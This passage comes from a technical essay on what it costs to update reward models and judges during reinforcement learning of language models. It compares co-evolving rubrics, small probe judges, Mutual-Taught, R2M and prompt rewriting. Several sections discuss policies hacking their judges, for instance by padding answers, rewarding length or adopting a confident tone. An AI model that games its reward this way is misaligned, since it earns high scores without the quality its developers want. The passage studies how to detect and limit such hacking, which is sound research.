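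The table covers only the policy's training and appears to leave out the generator's. When the generator trains, GRPO samples eight rubrics for each prompt, and the checker applies each rubric to eight responses and seven anchor answers. That makes 120 scorings per prompt, compared with 8 when the policy trains. One pass through the generator's 24,000 prompts to train the judge would take 2.88 million scorings, ten times the 288,000 needed for one pass through the policy's 36,000 prompts.

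These sums matter when comparing co-evolution with simpler remedies. Rubric Dropout, for example, slows the decline from overoptimization without a single extra judge call.

### Smaller judges

A criterion checker that needs less compute reduces the compute needed by every method that relies on one. Xie and colleagues built theirs from a 1.7-billion-parameter language model without changing its weights. They gave the model a question, an answer and one criterion, then trained a small linear classifier, called a probe, to predict GPT-4o's verdict from the model's activations at the last token.

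The probe on the small model's activations agreed with GPT-4o much more closely than the model's written verdicts did. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the probe scored 0.835 and the written verdicts scored 0.443. Written verdicts from an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.609.

The team then trained one 4-billion-parameter policy against the probe and another against the 8-billion-parameter judge. Comparing the two runs shows how much compute the probe saves.

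| Judge | Total judge time | Length of the whole run | Policy's final rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-billion-parameter probe | 2.33 hours | 8 hours 52 minutes | 0.643 |
| 8-billion-parameter written verdicts | 24.98 hours | 11 hours 12 minutes | 0.594 |

The probe needed less than a tenth of the judge time but shortened the whole run by only 21%, because judge calls run in parallel, and writing responses and updating the policy take the same time with any judge. A team that pays per judge call would save proportionally more money than time.

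The policy trained with the probe scored higher than the one trained with the larger judge, but part of the difference may come from the probe imitating the evaluator more closely. GPT-4o gave the final scores and had also supplied the probe's training labels, while the larger judge was not trained on GPT-4o's labels. In a blind test, members of the research team preferred the probe-trained policy to the untrained one on 72 of 100 examples, which is evidence that training with the probe improved the policy. The test did not include the policy trained with the larger judge.

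Probes on larger models were no better as training judges. Those on 4- and 8-billion-parameter models agreed with GPT-4o slightly more often, but the policies trained with them scored only 0.588 and 0.506. Xie and colleagues suspect that these probes gave most responses nearly the same high score, which left GRPO little to learn from.

They kept the probe frozen, so their experiment doesn't show how well it withstands a long run. It may well lose accuracy, since its agreement score fell to 0.741 on answers from two other language models. But a refresh would be nearly free, because relabeling 500 of the current policy's answers costs a few dollars and the classifier is tiny. With only 100 labeled questions, the probe scored 0.805, compared with 0.834 for 1,000. Frequent refreshes with GPT-4o's labels would remove most of the coverage error, but GPT-4o's own mistakes would remain.

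### Checking the new judge

Checking an updated judge properly can take more labels than updating it. Wolf and colleagues used 4,000 training labels over four rounds, but to track the true score they also evaluated 2,000 responses at each of about 20 checkpoints per round. That is about 160,000 evaluations per run, which was feasible only because a model stood in for human raters.

Confirming a small improvement with human judges takes many comparisons. If people prefer the new policy 52% of the time, about 2,500 are needed to put that result two standard errors above an even split. That is more than twice the number of labels in one of the training rounds above.

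A fixed test set of labeled pairs requires far fewer labels because a team can reuse it after every update. But it can miss the errors that matter, as it did with the frozen judge in *Cooper*.

Cost also limits how carefully researchers test their methods. Ding and colleagues say they ran each experiment only once because GPUs and judge calls are expensive.

### Using the policy's progress as a label

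Some methods update the judge without any fresh labels. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, assume that a newly trained policy writes better responses than its predecessor, and they use this assumption as the label. One cycle works as follows:

1. The old policy writes five responses to each prompt, and the reward model ranks them.
2. The policy trains on these rankings with DPO (direct preference optimization), which makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely without a reinforcement learning loop.
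3. The old and new policies both answer a set of prompts. The new policy's response counts as the better one.
4. A filter removes a pair if the reward model scores the new response lower than the old one by at least one standard deviation of its scores.
5. The reward model trains again from its original weights on the remaining pairs, mixed with pairs from step 2.

No outside information about true quality enters this cycle. The policy is trained to score highly under the reward model, which also filters the pairs, picks the best checkpoint, and stops the process if the new policy wins less than 60% of comparisons by the reward model's own scores.

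In the worked example with substance, length and tone, the first judge had weights (1, 0.8, 0.6), and the policy trained against it changed by the same amounts. Training the judge on a pair in which the new response is labeled better therefore increases all three weights by the same factor. This makes the judge more confident but doesn't change how it ranks responses. The label is correct, since the new response has a true value of 0.30 and the old one has 0, but it still teaches the judge to reward length and a confident tone.

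Mutual-Taught did better in experiments than this example suggests. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with it won 54.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for length, and 38.4% on Arena-Hard. The same DPO procedure with a frozen reward model reached 47.2% and 34.7%, even though it used more prompts to train the policy. On Arena-Hard, the Mutual-Taught policy's answers were about a fifth longer, so length may explain part of that gain.

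The reward model's average on RewardBench also rose, from 84.7 to 87.0. Its reasoning score rose from 86.4 to 95.7, while the combined average of the other categories did not change. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the starting policy, which was strongest in reasoning and therefore supplied better training pairs there.

If that is right, the useful information came from the policy's knowledge. Training a capable model to write preferred answers can improve it in ways that the reward model did not specifically reward, and comparing the old and new answers passes some of that improvement back to the reward model. This can help where the policy has knowledge that the reward model lacks. It can't correct a mistake that both make, or help once the policy has begun to hack the reward model. Shi and colleagues warn that overoptimization may occur if the cycles continue without limit. They ran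 two rounds and started the second from the original models.

### Showing the judge the policy's activations

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update the reward model after every policy update. Their method, R2M, also gives the reward model the policy's hidden states (its internal activations for each token) as an extra input. A small attention module picks out relevant parts of these states and blends them into the representation the reward model uses to compute its score. Each reward model update trains only this module and the final scoring layer.

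R2M gets its labels from the reward model's own scores. In the dialogue experiments, the policy writes eight responses to each prompt, and R2M labels the highest-scoring one as better than the lowest-scoring one. A second training objective widens the score differences within the group. Huang and colleagues argue that this can't create false distinctions because random noise in the scores cancels out on average, but systematic errors don't cancel. If the reward model overrates long answers, widening the gaps increases the reward for length.

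Any new information is therefore in the hidden states, and they seem to contain some. In the policy's deeper layers, two preferred responses have more similar hidden states than a preferred and a rejected one. After training with an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, the reward model picked the preferred response in 78.6% of held-out pairs, up from 72.3%. The policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose to 34.5%. It was 28.4% with a frozen reward model and 31.0% when only the scoring layer was updated, without the hidden states. Replacing the hidden states with random noise reduced the win rate to 25.4%.

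These results suggest that a policy's activations contain clues about quality that its reward model misses. This is also the most likely explanation for Mutual-Taught's gains. The results are weaker evidence about reward hacking. R2M's policies earned higher rewards and moved further from the starting policy, which Huang and colleagues interpret as resistance to overoptimization. But the rewards came from the judge that was being updated, and a policy that hacks its judge also earns higher rewards as it moves away. R2M's better win rates count in its favor, as do the Llama policy's answers, which were about 8% shorter than with the frozen model. The experiments had no gold reward to settle the question.

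Huang and colleagues describe the method's added time and memory as negligible, because the policy already computes its hidden states and the trainable module is small. The method requires access to the internals of both models, so it can't be used with a judge available only through a company's API.

### Rewriting the judge's prompt

Meta Policy Optimization keeps the judge's weights fixed and rewrites its prompt during training. This suits a judge that is a general language model following written instructions. Each update requires only the model calls that produce the new prompt, so it should use little compute.

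Any new information about quality has to come from whatever writes the judge's prompt. A language model that detects that padded answers are scoring well can add an instruction against padding. If it, like the judge, treats padding as thoroughness, the new prompt will keep rewarding it. A developer could use a fixed set of ranked answers to reject a rewrite that makes the judge less accurate, as MetaRubric does with its reference panel.

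### The costs side by side

The table compares the main approaches by what they require beyond training with a frozen judge. All of them, even those that need no new labels, depend on some input from outside the training loop.

| Approach | Labels | Added compute | Anchor still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online refresh with pooled labels | 1,000 per round in the four-round experiment | 10,000 judge-training examples per epoch over four rounds | Labelers who can recognize the policy's exploits |
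| Adversarial retraining, as in Adv-RM | About 1,000 automatically labeled pairs | Training an attacker and a new reward model in each round | A second reward model with different errors |
| Classifier trained on human examples | No ratings, but many examples of good work | Repeated updates of the classifier | The examples, plus a separate check of correctness |
| DynamicRubric | 24,000 prompts with ranked answers | About 20% more GPU hours than fixed rubrics for the policy, plus the generator's training | Ranked answers, refreshed as goals change |
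| EvoRubrics | Expert rubrics for 4,000 questions | About 3.6 times as long per question as fixed rubrics | The expert rubrics |
| Small probe judge, if refreshed | About 3,800 machine verdicts per refresh, for a few dollars | Almost none, and under a tenth of the judge time of an 8-billion-parameter model | Sound rubrics and a labeler more reliable than the probe |
| Mutual-Taught | None | New responses from both policies and a full retraining of the reward model | An outside test of whether the new policy is better |
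| R2M | None | A small update at every step | An outside test that the judge's own ranking is right |
| Meta Policy Optimization | None for the rewriting itself | The calls that rewrite the prompt | Ranked answers or a reference panel to test each new prompt |
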